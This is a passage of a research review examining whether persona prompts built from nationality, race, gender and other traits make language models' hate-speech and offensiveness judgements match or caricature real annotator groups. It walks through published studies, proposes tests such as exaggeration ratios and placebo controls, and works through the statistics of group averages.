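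Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, giving them extra training on real survey responses, and repeated the test.

| | Real people | Models with a persona prompt | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Share of answers matching the most common human answer | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |
| Average number of different answers per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

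Fine-tuning improved alignment for all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but greatly reduced the diversity of their answers. Many models gave nearly everyone the same answer. Asked how much they trusted people of other nationalities, 53.8% of real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to fine-tuning. When they compared different models, the better-aligned ones were not consistently less diverse. Prompting alone also produced less diversity than exists among real people, but much more than fine-tuning did.

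The diversity score combines differences between countries with differences between individuals, so it can't show how much of the loss was national. In D3CODE, nationality explained only 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. If the same is roughly true of values, most of the human score of 37.9 comes from differences between individuals. A model could lose that individual variety and still keep the average differences between countries.

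### Ratings of toxic messages

Wang and colleagues' study also contains the published comparison closest to an offence judgement. They asked Black, white and Asian participants to explain whether they found three messages toxic. One message was vulgar, one was in African American English and one was anti-Black. The models, given personas of those races, answered the same questions.

The models' answers were again less varied than people's, but Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal. They explain that neither the participants' race nor the persona's made much difference on this kind of task. This fits *CoMPosT*'s finding that specific topics produce less exaggeration than broad ones. An answer about one particular message may leave less room for the persona's identity.

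Three messages and three racial groups in one country are weak evidence about nationality. Llama's large rise in false negatives under national personas shows that a persona can have a large effect even on a yes-or-no question.

### Three tests for hate speech verdicts

To show convincingly that country personas produce caricatured hate speech verdicts, a study would need three results. Verdicts from two countries' personas would have to differ more than verdicts from the two countries' annotators. Answers from one persona would have to vary less than answers from people in that country. And the persona's mistakes would have to cluster on topics tied to the country's stereotype.

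**The gap between countries.** The simplest version compares how often each side flags posts:

exaggeration ratio = (share flagged by persona X − share flagged by persona Y) / (share flagged by country X − share flagged by country Y)

A ratio above 1 means the personas exaggerate the difference between countries, a ratio between 0 and 1 means they understate it, and a negative ratio means they differ in the wrong direction. A model's verdicts on individual posts should be compared with each country's majority label, and its probabilities with the share of annotators who voted "hate". Comparing verdicts with vote shares would make a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 majority seem to exaggerate.

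The CREHate scores that Lee and colleagues published allow a rough test of the gap for GPT-4. The estimates in the second section put the real difference between Singapore and South Africa, the pair that disagrees most, at about five points, or 79 posts.

If GPT-4 had reproduced this difference, it would have given both countries their own labels on about 79 more posts than it gave them each other's labels. If it had exaggerated the difference, that number would have been higher, but it was about two. Even if the estimate of 79 is double what it should be, GPT-4 greatly understated the difference.

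This calculation covers only real differences between the two countries. GPT-4 could also have produced false differences on posts where the countries agree, but naming either country changed at most 8% of its verdicts, so this can't have happened very often. The result is for one model from 2023 and is averaged over several prompt wordings.

Researchers could test whether a persona reproduces the disagreement within a country by giving a model the same persona many times and counting how often two of its answers to the same post differ. In CREHate, two Singaporeans would disagree on about 33% of posts and two Americans on about 27%. If a persona's answers differed on only 5% of posts, they would vary much less than either group's.

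A persona can easily fail this test for reasons unrelated to stereotyping. If the researcher removes the randomness from the model's answers, the persona will give the same answer every time. A platform that needs one decision per post also doesn't need varied answers. Low spread matters more when someone uses personas as a simulated panel, and it is evidence of caricature only alongside the other two results.

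**Where the mistakes fall.** Researchers would first need to list the topics in each country's stereotype, ideally before looking at any verdicts. Let E(X, T) be the error rate of country X's persona, scored on X's own labels, for posts about topic T. Then

concentration = [E(X, T) − E(X, other topics)] − [the average of the same difference for other countries' personas]

Subtracting the second part matters because some topics are hard for every persona. The mistakes should also go in the direction the stereotype predicts. If a Saudi persona is a caricature of a sexist man, it should miss abuse of women that Saudi annotators flag. False alarms on the same topic wouldn't support that explanation.

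Multi³Hate has the necessary country labels but only about 20 memes per topic. Each error rate would therefore have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so only a very strong caricature would be detectable.

| Test | Nationality and hate speech | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap larger than between annotators | GPT-4 understated the difference between Singapore and South Africa | Mixed results in surveys |
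| Less spread than among annotators | No published test found | Less variety in surveys (Zhang and colleagues) and in explanations of toxicity by race (Wang and colleagues) |
| Mistakes clustered on stereotyped topics | No published test found | Individual survey examples, such as the Russian one from Durmus and colleagues |

No one seems to have run all three tests on hate speech verdicts for the same countries and model. The claim that nationality personas caricature what a country finds offensive is therefore inferred from opinion surveys and free text, and the one available calculation on hate speech labels is evidence against it.

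### Stereotypes that are right on average

Defenders of country cues can reply that a generalisation about a country may be true. In Multi³Hate, Indian annotators called more of the memes hateful than Americans did, so a model that became somewhat stricter when given an Indian persona would be moving in the right direction. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* similarly says that country may be the most informative thing a model knows about a survey respondent, and that relying on it "could be sound cue use rather than stereotype activation".

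The three tests can distinguish an accurate generalisation from an exaggerated one. Suppose people in an invented country R are rightly known for taking offence at jokes about religion. Annotators in R flag 60% of posts about religion, compared with 40% in country S. Annotators in both countries flag posts on other topics equally often. The table compares three possible personas for R with a persona for S that flags the correct 40%.

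| | R's annotators | Accurate and varied persona | Accurate but flat persona | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious posts flagged | 60% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Gap from S | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 55 points |
| Chance that two answers to the same religious post differ | 30% | 30% | 0% | Under 10% |
| Wrong verdicts on religious posts | – | 15% | 15% | At least 35% |
| Wrong verdicts on other posts | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |

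All three personas rely on the same true generalisation. The flat persona fails only the test of spread, and a platform that wants the majority verdict might be happy with it. The caricature fails all three tests. It flags 95% of the religious posts and the annotators flag only 60%, so it must be wrong on at least 35% of them.

The tests won't catch every bad persona. A persona could flag the correct share of posts overall (60%) but choose the wrong religious posts. It would then show the correct gap from S, and its variety could look normal. Its mistakes would still cluster on religion, but they would include both misses and false alarms, whereas a caricature of easily offended people would produce mostly false alarms.

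## Personas built from gender, race, religion, politics and arbitrary traits

Few datasets have enough votes per country to compare a nationality persona with real people. Many more record annotators' gender, race, religion or politics, usually for Americans. Researchers have used these datasets to study sociodemographic prompting, which adds such traits to a prompt to get the model to judge as someone with those traits would.

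An early study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), covered seven datasets and seven models. Adding traits to the prompt could improve a model's answers, but the effect depended strongly on its wording and the model family. Later studies looked more closely at whether the answers move towards those of the named group.

### Offensiveness ratings by race and gender

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses POPQUORN, a dataset in which Americans rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. The version published in 2025 covers nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Flan-T5-XXL.

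When the prompt named no group, all nine models' ratings were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Some of that gap could be noise, because POPQUORN has fewer ratings from Black and Asian people. Their averages therefore vary more, and any model's ratings will tend to be further from them.

Sun and colleagues then named the group in the prompt, asking for example "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" This is a group forecast, since the model doesn't play a persona. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict the offensiveness ratings of Black and Asian annotators, but had no effect on GPT-4's predictions for Black annotators. It made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. GPT-3.5 also refused many requests, especially ones that mentioned Black people, so its scores leave out some comments.

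Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on POPQUORN and a set of tweets, and found that the models agreed more with white annotators. When they gave each group the same number of annotators per text, the gap shrank but remained for most models, so noise from unequal annotator numbers explains only part of it.

Instead of comparing averages, they compared the spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities that the model gave to the five answers. Let P(k) be the share of the model's probability on the lowest k answers and Q(k) the share of the group's ratings on those answers. Then

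distance = |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + |P(3) − Q(3)| + |P(4) − Q(4)|

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. The similarity would be 0 if the model put everything on one end of the scale and the group chose the other end.

One comment contains swearing about male politicians telling women what they can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it, and the two groups had the same average. The men split evenly between the middle rating and the one below it, while two of the women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", and the similarity between its ratings and those of the real women was 0.67. Perhaps the model predicted that women would agree with the comment and so wouldn't mind it.

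Eight people and one comment are too small a sample to prove anything, but the averages show a similar problem. The table gives offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
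| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The gap between Black and white annotators is 0.070, and the gap between the two personas is 0.106, about one and a half times as large, which is caricature by the definition in the previous section. Women and men gave nearly the same average rating, but the female and male personas differed by 0.043.

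In Occhipinti and colleagues' averages, the white and male personas slightly lowered the models' offensiveness ratings, which doesn't quite support their statement that ratings rose whichever group the prompt named. For race, the models put the three groups in the right order.

The personas made the models' ratings less similar to those of real people. Similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.074, about the same as moving 30% of the model's probability one step further from their ratings. It fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women. The Black persona shifted the ratings in the right direction but still made them less accurate, which suggests that the models were already rating many comments too harshly.

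The politeness results support this explanation. People rated the emails 0.58 on average, while the models rated them 0.38 without a persona. Most personas raised the models' ratings, and larger rises tended to improve the match more (a correlation of 0.75). But only 5 of the 11 personas shifted the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. For offensiveness, the correlation was −0.93, so larger rises tended to make the match worse.

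A persona can therefore improve a model's score by making the model less harsh or less lenient overall. This may have happened when Masud and colleagues named a country in the prompt for Flan-T5-XXL.

Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, by contrast matched every group's ratings better when the prompt named that group, although they started further from the human ratings. Model size did not affect how much a persona helped. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, and their comparison of 11 models with and without it is good evidence for that.

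### Five pairs of opposing personas

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) asked language models to judge hate speech, using nearly the same prompt as the earlier study of twelve countries: "Adopt the identity of" followed by a group. They used the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which has nearly 40,000 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter and over 135,000 annotations of them, mostly by people in the United States. They removed all "unsure" answers and tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Nemo and Qwen 3, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

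They first tested whether two personas disagree as much as the two groups do. They compared the groups' majority votes on comments that at least two members of each group had labelled, and compared the personas' labels on the same comments. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each comparison.

| Pair | Comments | People | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
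| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

In every pair, Llama's personas disagreed with each other far more than the real groups did. Its kappa of zero for religion may be because its Christian persona gave nearly every comment the same verdict. Kappa is zero whenever one judge gives the same answer to everything, and that persona also agreed with human votes at almost exactly chance level.

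Some of the disagreements between personas didn't exist among the human annotators. Men and women both labelled a joke about the Ku Klux Klan hanging a Black man as hateful, but Llama flagged it only with the male persona, and Nemo and Qwen flagged it only with the female persona.

Nemo looks much better on this test only because the test compares its personas with each other. Its verdicts agreed with the overall human majority no better than chance, with scores between −0.04 and −0.02. Two personas can disagree at a realistic rate and still be wrong about which comments each group finds hateful.

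That result is hard to explain, because Nemo agreed with people at 0.53 to 0.71 on the comments in the table when it had no persona, and it remained fairly accurate under national personas in the earlier study. If the researchers had accidentally matched Nemo's verdicts to the wrong comments, the personas would still agree with each other but would agree with people only by chance. This is speculation, but Piot and Parapar don't discuss the discrepancy, and it is worth checking before anyone relies on Nemo's apparent success.

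The human figures are also a doubtful target, because majorities of two or three people are noisy. By the earlier estimates, two panels of five from one country in CREHate would agree on about 81% of posts, which is a kappa of about 0.62 if both labels are equally common. The kappa between men and women here was 0.649. The datasets differ too much for a precise comparison, but most of the apparent disagreement between men and women could be chance. Lee and colleagues compared randomly mixed groups in their work on countries, but Piot and Parapar made no such comparison.

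The male and female personas of the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, agreed at 0.898, which Piot and Parapar describe as a collapse of demographic differences. But if men and women mostly agree about hate speech, 0.898 may be closer to the real level of agreement than 0.649. Sun and colleagues report that the POPQUORN study also found no significant gender difference in offensiveness ratings.

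### Abuse aimed at the persona's own group

People may judge a comment differently when it attacks a group they belong to. To test this, Piot and Parapar measured how well each group agreed with everyone outside it, once on comments about the group and once on all other comments:

in-group change = kappa on comments about the group − kappa on other comments

Black annotators agreed with outsiders more on comments about Black people (0.669) than on other comments (0.473), a change of +0.195. Gay annotators had a similar change of +0.207, but it wasn't statistically significant. White annotators, men and women all agreed with outsiders less on comments about their own group, with changes between −0.148 and −0.205.

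Llama's Black and gay personas changed by +0.080 and +0.329, in the same direction as the real groups, but its white persona changed in the opposite direction. Neither Nemo nor Qwen followed the human pattern consistently. Several comparisons use very few comments, and only 16 comments are about straight people.

Piot and Parapar describe a positive change as greater in-group sensitivity, but the measure doesn't show whether anyone became stricter. If Black annotators noticed abuse of Black people that others missed, their agreement with outsiders would fall. Testing whether a persona is more sensitive to attacks on its own group would also require knowing how often the persona and the group's real members flag such attacks.

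The equivalent test for nationality would be to compare an Indian persona's verdicts on abuse of Indians with its verdicts on other posts, and to make the same comparison for Indian annotators.

### Predicting another group's verdict

Piot and Parapar also told the model to set aside each persona's own opinion and predict the other group's. For example, the model played a man and predicted whether women would consider a comment hateful. The table shows Llama's agreement with the majority vote of the group being predicted.

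| Persona and group to predict | Persona's own verdict | Prediction of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Man, predicting women | 0.173 | 0.441 |
| Woman, predicting men | 0.033 | 0.425 |
| White, predicting Black people | 0.168 | 0.466 |
| Black, predicting white people | 0.218 | 0.473 |
| Christian, predicting atheists | 0.004 | 0.387 |
| Atheist, predicting Christians | 0.081 | 0.399 |
| Liberal, predicting conservatives | 0.502 | 0.509 |
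| Conservative, predicting liberals | 0.169 | 0.462 |
| Straight, predicting gay people | 0.492 | 0.462 |
| Gay, predicting straight people | 0.344 | 0.434 |

Eight of the ten predictions were much closer to the group than the persona's own verdicts were. Nemo and Qwen didn't benefit consistently, and most of their scores stayed near chance.

The improvement doesn't show that Llama captured the other group's views. Its predictions scored between 0.39 and 0.51 for every group, and most of the gain came from how poor the personas' own verdicts were. Its predictions for men and for women also agreed at 0.861, so they were nearly the same. Accuracy against the majority of all annotators improved too.

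Llama with no persona agreed with human votes at 0.496 for the gender pair and at up to 0.728 for the others. This is higher than the score for its predictions in every pair, although those figures come from smaller sets of comments with more votes behind each label. The simplest explanation is that the persona made Llama's judgement worse and asking for a prediction partly reversed the effect. A fair test of group knowledge would also score the prediction for women against men's votes, as the matched-country gain does for countries.

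For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, predictions were no better than the persona's own judgments, and sometimes slightly worse. Its personas were already more accurate, so there was less room for improvement. Asking for a prediction instead of a persona may therefore matter most for small models.

### Longer descriptions and more traits

A short persona gives the model almost no information about the person, so adding detail seems an obvious improvement. Gajewska and colleagues tried both short prompts and detailed profiles for personas from targeted groups. Piot and Parapar compared three levels of detail for the small Llama model, using its male and female personas.

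| Description | Agreement between male and female personas | Gain from predicting women | Gain from predicting men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the group only | 0.258 | +0.268 | +0.392 |
| Identity as part of a "lived experience" | 0.579 | +0.186 | +0.123 |
| Long biography | 0.937 | −0.191 | −0.325 |

How much the two personas disagreed depended heavily on what else the prompt included. Llama seemed to exaggerate the difference between men and women with the shortest description, and nearly erased it with the longest. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could have mistaken its result for a general fact about the model.

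However, the long biography is the same for both groups except for the group's name, so it doesn't really describe either one more richly. It describes someone who has heard people use language to demean and threaten people like them. Giving a man and a woman the same history of abuse would naturally make their verdicts more alike. A biography based on real members of each group might have a different effect.

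Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets. They asked five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, how a person with those traits would rate each text. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits. Mistral's agreement with annotators, for instance, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave their politics and whether they were LGBTQ. No model did best with all eight traits, and most did significantly worse with all eight than with their best combination.

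This result looks slightly stronger than it is, because the best of many scores will be high partly by luck. Eight traits can form 255 combinations, of which 92 have one to three traits and only one has all eight.

On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, none of the 31 combinations of its five traits did better than a prompt with no traits for three of the models. With that many combinations, one could have done better by luck, which makes the negative result more convincing. Naming race alone raised Qwen's agreement from 0.205 to 0.256, but naming age lowered Gemma's from 0.248 to 0.152.

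Kamruzzaman and colleagues also checked whether the traits that strongly affect human ratings are the most useful to name in a prompt. They found no significant relationship in any of 25 comparisons. They suggest that a trait helps more when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways, which men and women did not do when rating offensiveness. Most of these comparisons involve only five to nine traits, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

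### The words behind a verdict

A model given a persona could also reach the right verdict for reasons that the persona's group wouldn't recognise. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, using datasets in which annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. They gave three models demographic personas and compared the words the models picked with the words the annotators had marked.

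Personas made the models better at classifying hate speech but worse at picking out the words that people considered important. The personas also failed to match real members of their groups, and different personas mostly agreed with each other. The models flagged too much content as harmful with or without a persona.

If accuracy rises while the reasons get worse, the model probably hasn't learned to read the post as the group does. It could instead have changed its overall cut-off, although Yang and colleagues' results don't establish that. Checking reasons as well as labels would also be useful for country personas. If Singaporeans objected to a local slur in a post and a Singaporean persona flagged the post for an ordinary swear word, the persona would match their label for the wrong reason.

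### What carries over to nationality

These studies share prompts and models with the work on nationality, so the same problems with general strictness and wording probably affect country cues too.

The effects of these personas may differ in size from those of nationality personas. American men and women mostly know the same slurs, politicians and news stories, so naming a gender gives a model little information about what a comment means. Naming Singapore could help the model recognize a word as a local insult, so a country cue could help more. But training data probably contains far more text about race and gender in the United States than about what people in Singapore find offensive.

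Kamruzzaman and colleagues have a little direct evidence on whether naming a person's country helps. One of their datasets records people's country and tests whether models can identify the emotion a described event caused. Every demographic prompt made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate on it, so naming the country didn't help them. Mistral's and Qwen's gains came mostly from adding age to the prompt. But recognising emotions is a different task from judging abuse, and none of these models has more than 12 billion parameters.

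Their finding about useful traits may also apply to country cues. Even if annotators in two countries clearly disagree, a model may be unable to predict from the countries' names how they disagree.

### Placebo controls

Any words added to a prompt can change some of a model's answers. Medical researchers face a similar problem, since patients may improve from receiving a pill rather than from the drug in it. They give some patients a placebo to separate the two effects.

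Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, applied this idea to prompts, using nine kinds of cue. Four are clearly connected to culture: country, personal name, food and words for relatives. The other five have little or no connection to it: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, so a prompt could mention Japan or Morocco, or house number 8 or 44.

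The researchers tested Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of four datasets. The answers should depend on culture for two of the datasets, including one about etiquette in different regions, but not for the other two, which cover science and everyday morality. If a model used the cues appropriately, its answers should change most when a prompt combined a cultural cue with a cultural question, and should change little with arbitrary cues such as house numbers.

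GPT-4 was the only model that behaved this way. On all four datasets, the other three models' answers varied about as much with irrelevant cues as with cultural ones. If a house number changes as many answers as a country does, the number of changed answers is not evidence that the model knows anything about the country.

In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that are unstable when given arbitrary cues. They also found that some questions in the supposedly neutral datasets depend on culture, so some of the changes in answers to them may have been reasonable. None of the datasets is about offensive language.

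Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, came closer to offence judgements by testing placebo traits on POPQUORN. They gave GPT-4o and Claude either an annotator's real gender, race, age, occupation and education, or a random height, star sign, house number, hobby and favourite colour. The placebo traits also changed the ratings substantially, some of them more than demographic traits did. They found notable effects of gender, race and age, but no particular placebo value, such as one star sign, had a consistent effect.

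The size of a shift and its consistency are evidence of different things. If adding any persona changes a model's answers at random, the changes may be large, but the star signs Leo and Aries should have the same effect on average. If naming one country reliably makes a model stricter than naming another, the model is responding to the name, though possibly through a stereotype.

Schäfer and colleagues also included a control persona with no particular identity ("any gender, any race, any age"), a kind of control that the study of twelve countries lacked.

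Personality types are a less clean control. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* gave four open models personas based on the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, and their hate speech verdicts varied considerably between types. Its human survey found that personality was also related to how people labelled posts, so some of the variation could be realistic. But all five countries had labelled its CREHate posts hateful, so a personality type that made a model call one of them harmless moved the verdict away from every country's label.

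Equal movement doesn't prove that a country cue is useless either. Suppose a model matches 80% of a country's labels, and that a house number and the country's name each change 6% of its verdicts. If the house number changes verdicts at random, one change in five will be a correction. If three in five of the country's changes are corrections, the formula from the first section gives

house number: 0.06 × (2 × 0.2 − 1) = −0.036

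country: 0.06 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = +0.012

The house number lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and the country raised it by 1.2, although both changed the same number of verdicts. Placebo studies should therefore measure accuracy against each country's labels as well as count changed verdicts.

The matched-country gain uses a wrong country as the control. This is stricter than using a placebo such as a house number, which can't show whether the model needed the right country's name. GPT-4 passed Mukherjee and colleagues' test on other tasks but gained almost nothing from the right country on CREHate.

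No one seems to have published both controls for nationality and hate speech on the same model. On CREHate, this would mean rerunning Lee and colleagues' prompts with house numbers in place of countries and scoring the new verdicts against all five sets of labels.

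## Why group averages can improve when individual predictions do not

Including a country's name in the prompt could give a model accurate information about the people there and still barely help it predict how any one of them votes. Individual votes are much noisier than averages over many votes, so two studies from 2026 scored models on group averages. Both reached more optimistic conclusions than most research on personas. But a model's predictions of a group's average can improve even if they capture nothing about how that group differs from others.

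### Baseline, group deviation and residual

Wang and colleagues, whose *Anatomy of Socio-Demographics* found that no single trait explains more than 6.2% of the variation in votes on a post, split each vote into three parts:

vote = baseline + group deviation + residual

A vote is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would call the post offensive. The group deviation is the share of the person's group who would call it offensive, minus the baseline. The residual is the part of the person's vote that the baseline and group deviation don't account for, and it averages zero within the group.

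Suppose 40% of the broad pool and 50% of people in one country call a post offensive. The baseline is 0.40 and the country's deviation is +0.10. A person in that country has a residual of +0.50 if they vote "offensive" and −0.50 if they don't. The residual's variance (its average square) is 0.25, while the country's deviation squared is only 0.01.

Residuals partly cancel when they are averaged. If the residuals of n people are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. Averaging doesn't shrink the country's deviation, because everyone in the group shares it.

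The table compares two forecasts of the average vote of n people from this country. One ignores the country and predicts 0.40, and the other correctly predicts 0.50.

| People averaged | Residual variance | Squared error, country ignored | Squared error, country known | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |
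| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 80% |

Knowing the country reduces squared error by 0.01 in every row. That is a small share of the error in predicting a single vote, but a large share of the error in predicting an average of 100 votes.

A difference between a country and the broad pool can be invisible in yes-or-no predictions. If 30% of the broad pool and 45% of the country call a post offensive, the best guess for any one person is "not offensive" either way. Knowing the country then doesn't make individual predictions more accurate, even though it raises the expected average by 15 percentage points.

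The σ²/n rule assumes that people's residuals are independent, which may not hold for workers on one crowdsourcing site who share habits. If their residuals had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average for 100 people would be about 0.015, six times the figure in the table.

### What demographic profiles improved

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on D3CODE, POPQUORN and DICES, which contains chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. They prompted nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each annotator of each post, each model estimated the share of a broad pool of people that would find the post offensive, then predicted that annotator's own vote.

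In one condition, the model received only the post. In another, it also received the annotator's profile, which in D3CODE gives region, country, age, gender and socio-economic status. It then had to predict whether the annotator's group would find the post more, less or equally offensive compared with the pool. A further condition also instructed the model to reason about this question before answering.

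The researchers averaged the predicted votes within each group, and then across all annotators of a post, and compared these averages with those of the real votes. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on offensive posts and one on inoffensive posts, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Prompted models | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, individuals | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
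| Balanced accuracy, groups | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| Balanced accuracy, all annotators | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 |
| Squared error, groups | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error, all annotators | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Squared error of the model's direct estimate for the pool | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Profiles did not improve individual predictions but significantly reduced the squared error for groups and for all annotators together. In four smaller models that Wang and colleagues trained on the task, adding a profile also reduced group error, from 0.198 to 0.179, while individual accuracy fell slightly.

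Wang and colleagues conclude that profiles carry a group signal that individual noise had obscured, but noise alone can't explain their results. In the worked example, the benefit of knowing the country stays at 0.01 regardless of the number of people. In their data, it grew from 0.033 for groups to 0.059 for all annotators.

The largest improvement came in predictions for the whole pool, where knowledge of group differences should help least. Stricter and more lenient groups deviate from the pool's average in opposite directions, so their deviations roughly cancel when the groups are combined. Someone who knew exactly how Japanese and Brazilian annotators differ would predict each group better, but would gain little when predicting everyone together.

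### Less extreme estimates

A simpler explanation is that profiles made the models' averages less extreme. Without a profile, the prompt is identical for every annotator of a post, so the model should predict the same vote for all of them, making its predicted average either 0% or 100%. With profiles, some votes on a borderline post change, so the average can fall between those extremes.

Suppose 40% of annotators call a post offensive. If a model predicts "no" for everyone, its estimate of the group rate has a squared error of 0.16. If details in the profiles change 30% of its answers to "yes", the error falls to 0.01, even if the model picked the wrong 30%. Irrelevant details, such as house numbers, might reduce the error just as much.

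The last row of the table supports this explanation. Models without a profile had a squared error of 0.065 when they directly estimated the share of people who would be offended, about half that of the best average of predicted votes. Most of the error that profiles removed came from forcing the model to answer yes or no. Asking for a percentage removes more of this error without mentioning anyone's background.

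Profiles also reduced the error of the direct estimates, from 0.065 to 0.051. Some of that gain comes from averaging the answers to many slightly different prompts about the same post. When each answer was scored separately, the error fell only from 0.067 to 0.061, which wasn't statistically significant.

The direct estimates also became less extreme. Without a profile, the models estimated that fewer than 10% of people would be offended by 37.1% of the posts. With a profile, they did so for 26.9%, and with reasoning for 25.6%, compared with 16.8% in the real data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a profile leads the model to account for disagreement among people. This is plausible, and it makes the estimates more realistic for people in general, but any country's name might have the same effect.

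For example, suppose a model estimates that 10% of people would be offended by a post, when the real figures are 35% in one country and 25% in another. Naming either country in the prompt raises the model's estimate to 30%. The squared error falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025 for the first country and from 0.0225 to 0.0025 for the second. The matched-country gain is still zero, because the model gives the same estimate for both countries.

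Other results are harder to explain by less extreme estimates alone. Profiles improved how well the models ranked posts by average offensiveness, raising the correlation with the real ranking from 0.434 to 0.526 for all annotators. Moving every estimate towards the middle wouldn't change the ranking. But random changes of vote could improve it, because they would probably be most common on borderline posts and so would sort posts more finely than a plain yes or no.

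In their study of race and gender personas, Occhipinti and colleagues noted that a more spread-out prediction can score better without matching the group any better. To check for this, they counted how often a model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on spread. Base models still improved with personas on this measure, by an average of 0.032, compared with 0.014 on the original measure. Models trained to follow instructions had almost no average gain on either.

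Cai and Zafarani (2026) ran a more direct check in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* by testing wrong profiles. They trained classifiers to predict individual hate speech labels and reported AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful example above a harmless one. In the most favourable of four settings, adding real demographic data raised AUC from 64.73% to 66.01%. When they shuffled the data so that annotators had other people's traits, AUC was 64.54%. The real traits therefore carried information in that setting, but they changed AUC by no more than 0.18 points in the other three.

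Prompting worked less well than training. Cai and Zafarani added demographic traits to the prompts of three older models with about 7 billion parameters, and AUC fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 8 points. Wang and colleagues report no test with shuffled profiles, in which each annotator gets someone else's country but keeps the rest of their profile. Such a test would show whether the country contributed anything.

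### Knowledge of how a group differs

Wang and colleagues tested the models' predicted deviations separately. When the models were given a profile but not told to reason about it, they mostly predicted no deviation. When told to reason, they predicted some of the groups' overall tendencies, such as which groups call more posts offensive, so their predictions carried some information about what the first section calls cut-offs.

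Knowledge of rankings requires knowing which posts a group finds unusually offensive. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's general tendency:

post-specific difference = (group's average on the post − everyone's average on the post) − group's usual difference

If people in a country are usually 5 points less likely than others to call a post offensive, but are 15 points more likely to for one post, the post-specific difference is +20 points. The researchers then checked how often the model predicted the direction of this difference correctly.

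Only the prompted models that reasoned about the profile did significantly better than chance. They got less than 54% of directions right, compared with 50% for guessing. Their results improved on posts with larger differences, which suggests that this small advantage is real.

A perfect score wasn't possible, because the human averages are noisy too. Some groups had as few as five ratings on a post. If a group really differed by 10 points, five ratings would show the right direction only about two-thirds of the time. The models' predictions may be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest, but this test can't measure by how much.

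It also provides very little evidence about countries. The D3CODE test set has only 77 comments, and a typical country has one or two ratings per comment, as in the full dataset, so few countries could reach the minimum of five. Estimating one country's average on one borderline post with a standard error of five points would take about 100 raters from that country.

Wang and colleagues publish no results by country or region. In their closest test, they trained a small Llama model on D3CODE without any annotators from Oceania, Brazil or three other groups defined by age, gender and socio-economic status. The model's balanced accuracy on group averages was nearly the same for the excluded groups (0.572) as for the included ones (0.570), but its squared error was higher for the excluded groups (0.310 against 0.255). The results combine all five excluded groups and don't include a version without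 profiles, so we can't tell from them whether the word "Brazil" helped.

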